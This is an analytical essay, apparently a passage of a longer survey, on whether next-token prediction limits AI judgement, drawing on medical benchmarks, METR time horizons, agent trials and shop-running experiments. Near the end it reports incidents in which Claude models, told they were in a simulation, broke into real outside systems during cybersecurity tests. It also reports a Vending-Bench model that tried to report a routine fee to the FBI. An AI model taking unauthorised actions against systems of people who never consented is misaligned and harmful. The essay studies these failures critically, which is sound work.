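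Dreyfus mainly criticised software built from hand-written rules, which language models are not. He later accepted that neural networks, which learn from examples, don't need explicit rules. But any set of examples can support many different generalisations, and he doubted that a network would choose the ones people find sensible unless it shared their needs and had a similar body. One answer is that language models learn from text written by people who have those needs and bodies, so the text reflects much of what matters to them.

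Models also learn regularities that nobody stated. English speakers write "a big red ball" and hardly ever "a red big ball", though most couldn't explain the order, and models follow it too. Othello-GPT learned to track the state of the board from records of moves that never showed the board. So tacit knowledge, which people have but can't explain, can still leave enough traces in text for a model to learn it.

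Expert knowledge that nobody has written down is harder for models to match. Kahneman and Klein describe a study of intensive-care nurses who could tell that an infant was developing a life-threatening infection before blood tests came back positive, but couldn't at first explain how. The researchers asked the nurses about particular cases and identified a range of cues, some of which had never appeared in the nursing or medical literature. A few were the opposite of the signs of infection in adults.

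A model trained on that literature could have learned the missing cues only by inferring them from detailed notes on many infants, if the nurses had written down what they saw. It might also have applied the adult signs to babies. Once the researchers had described the cues, they could teach them to new nurses, and a model could read about them. Polanyi's objection would still apply to recognising the cues, because knowing that a certain change in an infant's colour is a bad sign doesn't enable anyone to spot it. A model would need images and practice for that, just as a nurse does.

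### Is human understanding also prediction?

Some psychologists and philosophers think the brain is largely a prediction machine. If they are right, saying that a language model only predicts is a weak objection. People do read predictable words faster, and their brains respond less strongly to them. For a time, language models seemed to strengthen the parallel, because the better a model predicted the next word, the better its probabilities matched people's reading times.

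Studies from about 2022 onwards found that, beyond a certain point, models that are better at predicting the next word match human readers less well, as Byung-Doh Oh and Tal Linzen explain in *To model human linguistic prediction, make LLMs less superhuman*. Oh and Linzen think the main reason is that models remember more than people do. After "Elvis Presley was born in the city of", a large model expects "Tupelo", which many readers don't know. It can also recall a word from thousands of words earlier, which readers usually can't. Models also have little trouble with "The old man the boat", where people stumble because "man" turns out to be the verb. A model may be able to keep both readings open at once. They describe the evidence for their explanation as preliminary, since most of it is correlational.

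The divergence may be specific to reading speed. *On the scaling relationship between cloze probabilities and language model next-token prediction* (Jacobs and Grobol, 2026) compared models' predictions with the words people wrote to complete sentences such as "He hated bees and feared encountering a". Larger models matched people better, at least up to 2.8 billion parameters, the largest size tested. But even the best model gave a probability of only about a quarter to words that three-quarters of people wrote.

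These studies provide very little evidence about the quality of a model's judgement. A reading time measures how much difficulty a reader had with a word, and a model could match every reading time and still give bad advice. Perfect recall of a patient's notes might well make a model more useful to a doctor, even though it would make the model a poor imitation of one.

### How much should one new fact change a diagnosis?

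Researchers have tested this more directly in medicine by giving models and practitioners the same cases. One format, the script concordance test, measures how people revise a judgement. *A digital recipe for enhancing clinical reasoning* lists four parts to each question: a patient, a possible diagnosis or treatment, a new piece of information, and a five-point scale for rating how that information changes the judgement.

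In an invented example, a patient has suddenly become breathless, and the doctor suspects a blood clot in the lung. An examination then shows no swelling in the legs. Such clots often start in a leg vein, but many patients have no swelling, so the finding should count only slightly against a clot. There is no single right answer. The usual scoring method compares each answer with those of a panel of experts, giving full credit for the most common choice and proportionate credit for the others:

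| A clot is now | Experts choosing this | Credit |
|---|---|---|
| Much less likely | 1 | 0.17 |
| Slightly less likely | 6 | 1 |
| Neither more nor less likely | 3 | 0.50 |
| Slightly or much more likely | 0 | 0 |

The experts on this panel would score 77 per cent on average, so a score of 70 per cent on such a test is only 7 points below the expert average.

In 2025, Liam McCoy and colleagues published a benchmark of 750 of these questions, drawn from ten sets used in several countries. PcMED Project's *Do LLMs Reason as Well as Attending Physicians?* summarises the results. OpenAI's o3 scored highest of the ten models, with 67.8 per cent, followed by GPT-4o with 63.9, DeepSeek R1 with 55.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro with 52.1. The study compared the models with 1,070 medical students, 193 doctors in specialist training and 300 qualified specialists. Reasoning models matched or beat the students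 on several of the ten sets, but didn't reach the level of the specialists or the more senior trainees.

The models chose the ends of the scale too often. They also tended to revise a diagnosis when the new fact should not have changed it. In the example above, a model that treated the absence of swelling as strong evidence would get a sixth of the credit.

It isn't clear what causes this overconfidence. An early version of the study, *Do Language Models Think Like Doctors?*, reported with some surprise that o1-preview did worse than GPT-4o, although it reasons before answering. PcMED Project's summary suggests that training models to reason step by step may make them less flexible, but o3, which ranked first, is also a reasoning model. ICT&health's *Study: AI falls short in clinical reasoning despite exam success* reports that some methods of making models more helpful have increased their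 overconfidence, which would make post-training partly responsible. Next-token pretraining alone can't explain a 16-point gap between models that all went through it.

Models did better at revising probabilities when the task was numerical. Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks*, used five cases in which 553 practitioners had estimated the probability of a disease before and after a test result. For example, if one in ten patients has a disease, and a positive result is nine times as likely in patients with the disease as in those without it, a positive result raises the odds of disease from 1:9 to 1:1, and the probability from 10 to 50 per cent. The practitioners' estimates varied far more than those of o1-preview or GPT-4, and in a case of suspected heart disease, o1-preview was much more accurate than the practitioners.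 The correct answers came from published research, whereas a script concordance test scores answers by their agreement with those of other doctors.

### Familiar cases with one decisive change

Other medical tests resemble the altered riddles that led models to look for a trick that wasn't there. These tests target the Einstellung effect, which psychologists first described in people. It occurs when a familiar method comes to mind so readily that it blocks a better one.

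Kim, Podlasek and colleagues wrote 100 multiple-choice questions of this kind for *Limitations of large language models in clinical problem-solving arising from inflexible reasoning* (2025). In one, a lethargic patient is taking a blood thinner, which would normally raise the suspicion of bleeding in the brain, but the question also states that the patient has no brain. The right answer is to find out more before treating anything, and GPT-4o did not choose it. In another, an amputation prevents the usual blood pressure measurement, and o1 recommended a special forehead cuff that does not exist.

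Five doctors averaged 66 per cent. The best models, DeepSeek R1, DeepSeek V3, Gemini 1.5 Pro and o1, scored between 48 and 52 per cent, and repeated runs showed that they were overconfident. All the models date from 2024 or around the start of 2025, so the scores are weak evidence about current models.

The questions were also hard for doctors. On 20 of the 100, at least three of the five doctors chose the wrong answer. DeepSeek R1 scored 51 per cent on those 20, while the doctors scored 36 per cent. Kim and colleagues suggest that next-token training biases models towards common medical phrasing. The models' wrong answers are consistent with that explanation, but learning from the same textbooks by any other method could produce the same errors, and people make similar mistakes without next-token training.

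*MedEinst* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) uses pairs of cases to separate fixation from ignorance. In an invented example, both versions describe a man with a burning pain behind his breastbone and differ only in the timing of the pain. In the original version, it comes on when he climbs stairs and stops when he rests, which suggests angina. In the altered version, it comes on when he lies down after a meal, which suggests acid reflux.

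The "bias trap rate" is the share of correctly diagnosed original cases for which the model gave the same diagnosis to the altered version. If a model correctly diagnosed 80 of 100 originals and repeated the diagnosis for the altered versions of 20 of those, its rate would be 20 out of 80, or 25 per cent. If a model couldn't recognise angina, it would misdiagnose the original angina case, and that pair would be excluded.

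The benchmark has 5,383 pairs of cases covering 49 diseases. Chen and colleagues report that leading models did well on the original cases but often gave the wrong answer that the rewritten ones were designed to prompt. In more than 35 per cent of its errors, GPT-5 ignored the decisive findings, and in the rest it mentioned them but reasoned badly. A language model rewrote the cases, which could have introduced errors, but four doctors checked 1,500 pairs and judged 96 per cent of them sound.

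### Models against doctors

Questions written so that familiar patterns lead to the wrong answer can reveal a weakness without showing how often it matters. Most patients with the signs of a common disease do have that disease, so a model that relies too heavily on common patterns may do less harm in an ordinary hospital than these scores suggest.

Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues tested this with 76 randomly selected patients from the emergency department of a Boston hospital. OpenAI's o1 and two specialists each read each patient's record as it stood at three points and listed possible diagnoses. Two other specialists graded the lists without being told who had written them, and could hardly ever tell. The table shows how often a list included the exact diagnosis or one very close to it.

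| Point in the patient's stay | o1 | Doctor 1 | Doctor 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arrival, after a first assessment | 67.1% | 55.3% | 50.0% |
| After seeing an emergency doctor | 72.4% | 61.8% | 52.6% |
| Admission to a ward | 81.6% | 78.9% | 69.7% |

The model's lead over the doctors was largest at the start, when the least information was available. This is hard to reconcile with a general claim that text prediction can't support judgement under uncertainty, though o1 was also trained with reinforcement learning. The comparison included only two doctors, and the graders gave the same score only 54 per cent of the time.

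The same paper's more striking result deserves less weight. On five cases about what to do next for a patient, o1-preview scored 89 per cent and doctors using conventional resources scored 34 per cent. But allenlimd points out in *Enumeration Versus Reasoning in Large Language Model AI Clinical Benchmarks* that the scoring awarded points for 22 items and deducted none for unnecessary or wrong tests. A model that lists everything will therefore outscore a doctor who orders only the two tests that matter.

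A model's training data may also include the solutions to published diagnostic puzzles. Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues checked for this using 143 cases from a medical journal. The model's accuracy was 79.8 per cent on cases published before its training data ended and 73.5 per cent on later ones, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

*Performance of Clinical AI System and Physicians and Frontier Language Models* (Nkansah, Plotnitskaya and colleagues, September 2026) includes much newer models. The researchers wrote 150 fictional cases in Polish and had models and eight Polish doctors question a simulated patient before giving a diagnosis and a treatment plan. The "looser match" column also accepts reasonable alternatives to the main diagnosis. Other doctors rated the treatment plans, and the scores run from 0 to 100.

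| Who answered | Main diagnosis correct | Looser match | Treatment score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctorina | 82.0% | 97.3% | 83.7 |
| Kimi K3 | 78.7% | 91.3% | 82.4 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 74.0% | 90.0% | 86.6 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 70.7% | 82.0% | 73.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 66.7% | 78.7% | 62.9 |
| Doctors | 57.0% | 85.0% | 61.2 |

Most of the researchers work for the company that makes Doctorina, a commercial system built on language models. This is a reason to be cautious about Doctorina's scores, but less so about those of its competitors, Claude Opus 5 and Kimi K3. However, the reviewers rated the competitors' answers in a separate batch from the doctors', so the two sets of ratings may not be fully comparable.

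On the looser measure, the doctors trail Claude Opus 5 by five points instead of 17 and move ahead of GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini. Many of their "wrong" diagnoses were evidently reasonable, and a further test might have settled them. For both models and doctors, a correct diagnosis was only weakly related to a good treatment plan, so a test of diagnosis alone would have missed much of what the reviewers cared about.

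### What a written case leaves out

Someone has to write a case down before a model can assess it, and that takes judgement too. Suppose a note reads "sudden severe headache, stiff neck, no injury". Its writer asked how quickly the pain came on, thought to check the neck, left out the patient's remarks about her new glasses, and used the words a textbook would use. The writer has done much of the work of recognising the situation before the model reads the note.

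Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues acknowledge that clinicians had cleaned up their prepared cases. Their emergency records were unedited, but nurses and doctors had written them after seeing the patients. The specialists worked from the same text as the model, so they couldn't hear how distressed a patient sounded or notice a worrying skin colour. Experienced nurses and doctors might be expected to do best when they can observe such signs. The comparison is a fair test of reading records, but it doesn't show whether the model or the specialists would do better at the bedside.

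Messier text seems to be harder for models. BRIDGE, a benchmark from the hospital group Mass General Brigham, uses health records and patient visits. Medical Economics (2026) reports that the top models score about 92 on medical exams but at most 44.8 per cent on BRIDGE's tasks. The tasks also differ from exam questions in other ways, so messy text can't explain the whole gap.

Another study from the same group found that 21 models were good at naming the final diagnosis from full information but, according to Mass General Brigham's *AI Remains Lacking in Clinical Reasoning Abilities*, worse at listing the possibilities when information was lacking. This is consistent with the emergency results, where the model was also least accurate at the start, though still more accurate than the doctors.

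*A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to testing a model without a written case. At a Boston clinic in 2025, 100 real patients chatted by text with AMIE, a Google system, up to five days before an urgent appointment. AMIE had to get the facts by asking questions. Its list of possible diagnoses included the one in the patient's chart eight weeks later in 90 per cent of cases, and its top three included it in 75 per cent. Reviewers who didn't know whether a list came from AMIE or a doctor found AMIE's diagnoses about as good as the doctors'.

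AMIE runs on Gemini 2.5 Pro without additional medical training. Its developers instruct it to keep a list of missing information, ask the patient for it, and read its summary back for correction. In Bean and colleagues' study, members of the public used chatbots without this procedure and often left out the deciding symptom. The procedure may therefore explain some of the difference between the two results, though the patients and tasks also differed.

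The clinic had already screened out emergencies, and the study excluded pregnant patients, mental health problems and anyone with more than one main complaint. A doctor watched every chat in case it became unsafe, but never had to stop one. The patients' own doctors received AMIE's list before the appointment, so it could have influenced both their diagnoses and the chart used as the answer key.

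The doctors' plans for what to do next were more practical and cost-effective than AMIE's, and about equally safe. Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues' comparison doesn't isolate the reason. The doctors could examine the patient, and they knew what their clinic could arrange that week, which rarely comes up in a chat about symptoms.

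## Do errors build up, and does judgement hold, over long real tasks?

A diagnosis is one decision, but running a shop or building a website takes hundreds, and a mistake in one can spoil many others. Yann LeCun thinks language models are badly suited to such work because they write one token at a time and can't take one back. At a debate in March 2023, he showed a slide titled "Autoregressive LLMs are Doomed".

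His argument assumes that every token has the same chance e of being wrong, that errors are independent of each other, and that a single error spoils the answer. The probability that an answer of n tokens is flawless is then

(1 − e)^n

If e is 0.01, a 200-token answer is free of errors about 13 per cent of the time, and a 1,000-token answer about once in 23,000 attempts.

Bachmann and Nagarajan trace versions of this argument to older research on programs that learn by imitation. A program that learns to steer by copying a good driver gets no examples of returning from the edge of the road, because the good driver never goes there. Teacher forcing leaves a similar gap because it always shows the model correct preceding tokens.

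### When the formula applies

The arithmetic is right, but all three assumptions are doubtful for ordinary text. Errors tend to cluster, for example when a model misreads a question and gets everything after that wrong. If 99 per cent of a model's answers are flawless and the rest are entirely wrong, its average error rate is also 1 per cent per token.

Many errors are also harmless. The formula treats one exact sequence of tokens as the right answer, so "sofa" counts as an error if the expected word was "couch". A model can't delete a token, but it can write "that's wrong" and correct itself, or run a test and fix what fails.

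Harmless and repaired errors affect the formula in the same way, because both lower the rate of errors that matter. The table starts from an error rate of 1 per cent per token.

| Errors that are harmless or repaired | Flawless answers of 200 tokens | Length at which half the answers are flawless |
|---|---|---|
| None | 13% | 69 tokens |
| 90% | 82% | 693 tokens |
| 99% | 98% | about 6,900 tokens |

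Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, turn the formula round to find how long a task a model can complete. If each step succeeds with probability p, the number of steps it can complete with an overall success rate of s is

H = ln(s) / ln(p)

Raising accuracy from 99 to 99.9 per cent makes the longest achievable task ten times as long, even though the gain looks small on a short test. The formula LeCun used to argue that language models are doomed therefore also predicts very fast progress once they become fairly reliable.

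Some tasks do come close to his assumptions. In October 2026, OpenAI released mathematical results from an internal model. The next day, it withdrew three manuscripts because a sign error undermined one argument and the work that depended on it, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). It also revised 14 others. A single wrong symbol in a proof can invalidate everything after it, but someone who finds the error can often repair the proof.

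### Do mistakes lead to more mistakes?

Sinha and colleagues tested whether errors are independent. They gave models a list pairing common five-letter words with numbers from −99 to 99. In each turn, the model received a word, looked up its number and added that number to a running total. If "apple" stood for 12 and "chair" for −30 (invented values), the total would go from 0 to 12 and then to −18. The task requires no planning or outside knowledge, so it tests only whether a model can keep carrying out simple steps.

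Five of the seven open models in the first experiment were almost perfect on the first step. But even the best, Qwen3-32B, had made a mistake in more than half of its runs by turn 15. Its accuracy on each turn fell as the task went on. If it had stayed at 99 per cent, mistakes would have taken 69 turns to reach more than half of the runs.

The decline could have come from the longer conversation or from the model's own earlier mistakes. To separate the two, the researchers replaced the model's previous answers with ones they had written, and chose what share of these were wrong. They then checked whether the model added the next number correctly, without penalising it for starting from a wrong total.

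Both causes lowered accuracy. Even with an entirely correct history, the smaller models were less accurate at turn 100 than at the start, so length alone did some harm. Accuracy fell further as the share of wrong answers in the history rose, an effect Sinha and colleagues call self-conditioning. It makes errors build up faster than in LeCun's formula, because each error raises the chance of another.

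Larger models kept going for many more turns. The largest ones tested, each with more than 200 billion parameters, were nearly perfect at turn 100 when their history was correct. They still got worse when the history contained mistakes, so size overcame the problem with length but not self-conditioning.

Qwen3 models overcame this effect when thinking was switched on, and were about equally accurate at turn 100 whether their previous answers were all wrong or all right. When thinking was off, asking models to check their own answers helped less, but removing earlier turns from their input reduced the effect.

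Thinking also let models complete far more steps in a single turn. Without a chain of thought, even the largest models couldn't reliably add more than six numbers at once. The table shows how many numbers four reasoning models from 2025 could add with at least 80 per cent accuracy. The last column gives the equivalent error rate per step, calculated with the formula.

| Model | Steps in one turn | Implied error rate |
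|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2,176 | 1 in 9,750 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 432 | 1 in 1,940 |
| Grok 4 | 384 | 1 in 1,720 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 120 | 1 in 540 |

Sinha and colleagues suspect that self-conditioning comes from next-token prediction. A model that has learned to continue text with whatever is most likely will follow a list of wrong sums with another wrong sum, just as it will follow a pattern of good examples in a prompt. They suggest that reinforcement learning may reduce this tendency by rewarding success at the task. This fits the results, but a simpler possibility is that the mistakes had less influence on the thinking models because their earlier reasoning was deleted after each turn and their new reasoning didn't refer back to their old answers. The study also didn't include a model trained on a different objective.

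The fix may not extend to less structured tasks. In Laban and Hayashi's multi-message conversations, the reasoning models did no better than the others. Looking up a word and adding its number is the same operation every time, so a model can redo it without relying on its earlier output, but it is harder to start over when the earlier turns contain a half-finished design.

### What a 27-hour time horizon means

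*Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures the length of tasks that models can complete. METR estimates how long each task takes a human expert, then fits a curve for each model that predicts its chance of success from that time. The model's time horizon is the task length at which the predicted chance of success is 50 per cent. A model with a two-hour horizon succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a human expert two hours, however long the model itself takes.

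In March 2025, the longest horizon was about an hour. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that by November 2026 it was as much as 27 hours, on new and harder tasks. A program that takes an expert three or four days to write involves many thousands of tokens. If one token in a hundred were fatally wrong, no model would finish it. The compounding argument has failed as a prediction about what autoregressive generation could achieve, although errors can still build up at a much lower rate.

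A 50 per cent success rate is far below what most employers would accept, though. Suppose a model is equally likely to fail in each hour's worth of work, as the compounding formula assumes. A model with a horizon of 27 hours would then manage these lengths at higher levels of reliability:

| Required success rate | Longest task |
|---|---|
| 50% | 27 hours |
| 80% | 8.7 hours |
| 95% | 2 hours |
| 99% | 23 minutes |

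METR fits a different curve, so the real figures will differ, but the drop is steep under any reasonable assumption. How much the drop matters depends on the consequences of a failed attempt. If a program can test the result, a user can run the model several times and keep a version that works. If no one can tell which attempts failed, the user has to check all of them or accept the risk.

The horizon is also less precise than it looks. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data and found that the estimated doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent under every variation. But people differ greatly in how long they take on the same task. If METR's human times were all too high or too low by a typical difference between people, the horizons would be wrong by a factor of 2.3. The true horizon behind an estimate of 27 hours could then be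 anywhere from 12 to 62 hours.

Some doublings in task length are also harder for AI than others. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, used results from 26 AI systems on 228 tasks to estimate how a task's difficulty for AI rises with the time it takes a human. Difficulty hardly rose between two and 30 minutes, but rose steadily for longer tasks. Going from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, even though both are tenfold increases.

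Human time can also be a poor measure of how much judgement a task needs. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) at METR, who introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, timed people with relevant expertise but no particular knowledge of the task. Such a person might spend most of a day working out how an unfamiliar program fits together, which a model can do quickly by reading all of it. An employee who already knew the program might finish the task in an hour, and would know things about the program that were never written down.

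### Tasks without an answer key

Most of METR's tasks have answers that a program can check, and such tasks are the easiest to use for reinforcement learning. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that progress had sped up on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics. It warns that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks whose answers are harder to check.

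METR has begun to test some of those tasks too. In one, a model designs a new test of AI abilities, and METR's researchers judge whether they could use it. They considered none of the models' designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). But METR rated the designs from recent models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. In another task, models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

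A good test must measure something important, be the right difficulty, and have no loophole that lets a model pass for the wrong reason. The designer has to work out much of this from knowing what the researchers need. There is no formula for this, and nobody can produce a million graded examples for a model to practise on.

METR (2026) saw a similar weakness when it evaluated Claude Mythos 5 in June. It gave the model 38 of its hardest software tasks. The model could do difficult technical steps and solved some tasks that no public model had solved before, but it occasionally misinterpreted subtle instructions. On a more open-ended research task, it also made poor choices about which measures of success to focus on and which information to prioritise.

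By September, METR (2026) had judged Claude Mythos 5.2 to be a substantial step above Fable 5.1, an earlier Anthropic model, on verifiable tasks. METR thought, with some uncertainty, that Mythos 5.2 was unlikely to be able to fully automate AI research and development.

This gap suggests that training matters more than the act of predicting tokens. Models write both proofs and research plans one token at a time, but reinforcement learning can correct proofs far more often and more accurately. This fits Kahneman and Klein's view that skilled judgement depends on feedback. The evidence isn't conclusive, because open-ended tasks may also be inherently harder.

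### Inside the companies

OpenAI has measured how its own researchers' agents do on real assignments. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the company's estimates of how often agents finished without human help:

| Time the task would take a person | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

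Success rates at least roughly doubled in seven months, but the agents still finished fewer than half of the shorter tasks on their own. By this measure, they succeed half the time on tasks of a few hours at most, compared with METR's figure of 27 hours. OpenAI warns that researchers may have changed which tasks they delegate, so the rise could partly reflect researchers choosing tasks better.

A task's difficulty also depends on the kind of work involved, not just its length. Between August and mid-October, agents succeeded without help 79 per cent of the time when monitoring training runs for problems, but 25 per cent of the time when writing the code that runs finished models for users.

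People also supplied some of the judgement in tasks that succeeded. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* reports that over the first seven months of the year, more than half of the agents' successful four-to-eight-hour tasks needed at least one human intervention. A researcher who sees an agent solving the wrong problem can redirect it with a sentence. In a benchmark that checks only the final result, the same mistake would count as a complete failure if nobody corrected it, or as a success if somebody did.

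OpenAI's researchers still criticised the agents' research judgement and complained of "AI slop", according to The Rundown AI. They credited people with the GPT-6 Astra ideas discussed in the interviews. But they said OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, had helped produce important insights for training that model's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. One researcher had "no confidence" that the human advantage in ideas would last.

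In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the commentator Ramez Naam (2026) compared internal figures from OpenAI and Google with time horizons estimated from benchmarks. At a success rate of 80 per cent, the benchmark-based horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam concludes that benchmarks greatly exaggerate what models can do in real work. These ratios are rough because they depend on converting one kind of benchmark score into another and on comparing an outsider's time with an insider's, but measurement alone is unlikely to explain a difference this large.

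Epoch AI, a research group, tested six models on its own staff's work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, even though Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra had the highest scores on Epoch's index of AI benchmarks. These were current models that could reason, so neither scale nor reasoning had yet been enough to meet that standard.

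### Would someone accept the work?

In software, one practical test is whether a project's maintainers would accept a change. A change can pass every automated test and still duplicate an existing function, ignore the project's conventions or make the next change harder. Maintainers may never have written these standards down, because regular contributors already know them.

FrontierCode 2.0, which the coding company Cognition launched in October 2026, grades AI-written changes by whether a maintainer would merge them. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 49.1 per cent, the best result in Anthropic's comparison the following month. This standard is much stricter than passing tests, so a model that meets it about half the time must already follow many conventions. The surrounding code helps because it shows how the maintainers like things done, even when they haven't written it down.

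Tests in other professions give very different impressions of how close models are to human work. For *GDPval* (2025), OpenAI asked experienced professionals in 44 occupations to write tasks based on their jobs, such as preparing a legal brief or a nursing care plan. Other professionals compared a model's work with a human expert's without knowing which was which. They rated the work of Claude Opus 4.1, the best model in the first round, at least as good as the expert's in 47.6 per cent of comparisons. By December 2025, OpenAI was reporting 70.9 per cent for GPT-5.2.

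The *Remote Labor Index* (2025), from the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI, tested AI systems on 240 projects that freelancers had completed for pay, including animations, architectural drawings and games. Reviewers judged whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's version. The best system met this standard in only 2.5 per cent of projects. Reviewers most often rejected work because it was poor quality, followed by missing or incomplete parts, and some files would not open.

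The two tests used models from about the same time, so the difference comes mostly from the tasks. Many of the freelance projects needed visual work and specialised software, which 2025 systems handled badly. GDPval's tasks also came with the relevant files and detailed instructions, so the person who wrote the task had already decided what mattered. When OpenAI shortened the instructions, GPT-5 had to work out more of the context and did worse. In the original version, when experts preferred the human's work, the most common reason was that the model hadn't fully followed its instructions, though GPT-5's main problem was formatting.

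Those scores are about a year old, and current models would almost certainly do better on both tests. The reasons for failure will stay useful for longer as evidence about judgement. A file that won't open shows a lack of skill or that nobody checked it, while a polished report that answers a slightly different question shows that the model misread what the client wanted.

### Running a shop

Running a business is a long task with unstated goals. In *Vending-Bench* (2025), Axel Backlund and Lukas Petersson of Andon Labs had models run a simulated vending machine for months of simulated time, ordering stock, setting prices and paying a two-dollar daily fee. Claude 3.5 Sonnet made more money on average than the one person who tried it, but every model had some runs that failed.

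Many of these failures began with a small misreading. In one run, the model assumed that an order had arrived because the delivery date had come, though the goods weren't due until later that day. When it couldn't restock the machine, it decided that the business had failed. It then treated the daily fee as theft and tried to report it to the FBI. No single step was difficult, but the model kept building on its first assumption instead of going back to question it, much as self-conditioning would predict. The failures showed no clear link to when the context window filled up, so running out of space didn't explain them.

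In *Project Vend* (2025), Anthropic and Andon Labs then let Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small, real shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. The model found suppliers and resisted attempts to make it order dangerous goods, but it lost money. When a customer offered $100 for six cans of a Scottish soft drink that cost $15 online, it replied only that it would keep the request in mind. It sold metal cubes for less than it had paid. It also charged $3 for a cola that employees could take free from a fridge next to the shop, and kept doing so after a customer pointed this out.

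Employees also talked the model into giving discounts. When someone pointed out that a staff discount made little sense because nearly all its customers were employees, the model agreed and announced a plan to end discounts, but it was offering them again within days. As in the car wash example, the model could state the deciding fact but didn't act on it.

Newer models with better tools did much better in a second trial, and by the end of 2025 the shop was mostly making a profit. The models still missed some hidden constraints. When an employee proposed a contract to buy onions months ahead at a fixed price, they responded favourably until someone mentioned that a 1958 American law bans onion futures. Few human shopkeepers would have known about that law. Selling at a loss was a worse failure of judgement, because any shopkeeper would know to avoid it.

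Anthropic suspects that many of the problems came from training the models to be helpful, because the models often treated customers more like friends than like people to do business with. If so, those problems came from post-training. The models, tools and instructions all changed together, so the trials can't show how much each contributed to the improvement.

### When the simulation was real

In some tasks, the most important thing for a model to judge is whether the situation is real. Between July and September 2026, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which Claude models broke into outside systems during tests of their cybersecurity skills. The models had been told they were in a simulation, but a set-up mistake had connected them to the internet. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) concluded that the models had discounted evidence that their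 surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly. It judged the behaviour misaligned, but found no attempt to hide it.

The misleading instruction matters in judging these failures. A model that reads "this is a simulation" has good reason to believe it, since developers often test models in simulations designed to look real. Suppose such a statement is true 999 times in 1,000, and the model then sees evidence that is 100 times as likely if the system is real. The odds are still about ten to one that it is in a simulation, so believing the instruction would be reasonable.

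Acting on the belief that the target is simulated would not be justified. In this invented example, there is a 9 per cent chance that the target belongs to someone who never agreed to the test. Stopping to ask delays the work by a few minutes if the target is simulated and prevents serious harm if it isn't. A cautious human tester would stop well before thinking that the system was probably real. The right decision depends on what happens if the likely explanation is wrong, so a model can estimate the probabilities perfectly and still make the wrong choice.

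Like the short distance in the car wash question, the instruction was a prominent cue that pointed to the wrong action. Here, though, the models could see the evidence against it, so missing information can't fully explain what they did. Next-token prediction might make a model too ready to continue the story that its instructions begin. Reinforcement learning could have the same effect if it takes place in simulations that reward finishing the task but give nothing for a false alarm. Anthropic's incidents can't separate these causes, because every model involved had both kinds of training.

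## Do the failures shrink as models grow and learn to reason?

The best models can now complete far longer tasks than they could in early 2025. A new model usually has more parameters, training data, reinforcement learning and time to reason, as well as better tools, so the progress that people often attribute to scale may also have other causes.

Greater scale and reasoning help with different failures. In Xu and colleagues' graph puzzles, going from a tiny transformer to GPT-4o added only two steps of latent planning, while a written chain of thought removed the difficulty. However large a model is or well it reasons, it still needs a tool or an answer from the user to know whether a particular shop is open today.

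Epoch AI combines scores from many benchmarks into a single index. A few pairs of models on it differ mainly in one respect:

| Main difference | Models compared | Index score |
|---|---|---|
| Ten times the parameters | Llama 2 with 7 billion and 70 billion | 98 → 114 |
| About seven times the training data | Llama 2 and Llama 3, both with 70 billion parameters | 114 → 123 |
| Training to reason | Qwen3-235B Instruct and Thinking | 139 → 145 |

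These comparisons are rough because Meta also improved the quality of Llama 3's data, and most of the scores are uncertain by several points. Since September 2024, when the first reasoning models appeared, the highest score has risen by 14 points a year, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning before then. Developers changed much else in those years, so the trend doesn't isolate the effect of reasoning.

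### Why a lower average can hide a rare error

A scaling law describes how a model's average next-token loss falls as developers increase its size and training data. Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind fitted the best-known one in 2022:

L = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

Here N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and A, B, α and β are constants estimated from experiments. E is the irreducible loss, which would remain even with an unlimited model and unlimited data. With Hoffmann's constants, a model with 70 billion parameters trained on 1.4 trillion tokens has a loss about 0.25 above E, using natural logarithms. Increasing both N and D tenfold takes about 100 times as much computation and halves that excess to 0.12.

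E combines harmless uncertainty, such as whether the next word is "sofa" or "couch", with important uncertainty about facts that the text leaves out, as in Corielli's sufficiency gap. The rest of the loss is an average, so it can fall a long way while a rare mistake remains.

Suppose the training text has 10,000 passages in which someone chooses how to make a short trip, and in one of them the person has to bring the car. In this invented example, a developer could improve the model in either of two ways:

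| Improvement | Fall in average loss per choice |
|---|---|
| Raise "drive" from 1% to 99% in the one unusual passage | 0.0007 bits |
| Raise the correct word from 90% to 91% in the other 9,999 | 0.016 bits |

The small gain on ordinary trips lowers the average 24 times as much as fixing the unusual passage does, though hardly any user would notice the gain. Fixing the unusual passage changes the answer from almost always wrong to almost always right.

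Rare cases still affect training because a confident mistake has a large loss whenever it occurs. A bigger model may also learn the rule from other text, such as stories about garages, but a falling average loss doesn't show whether it has.

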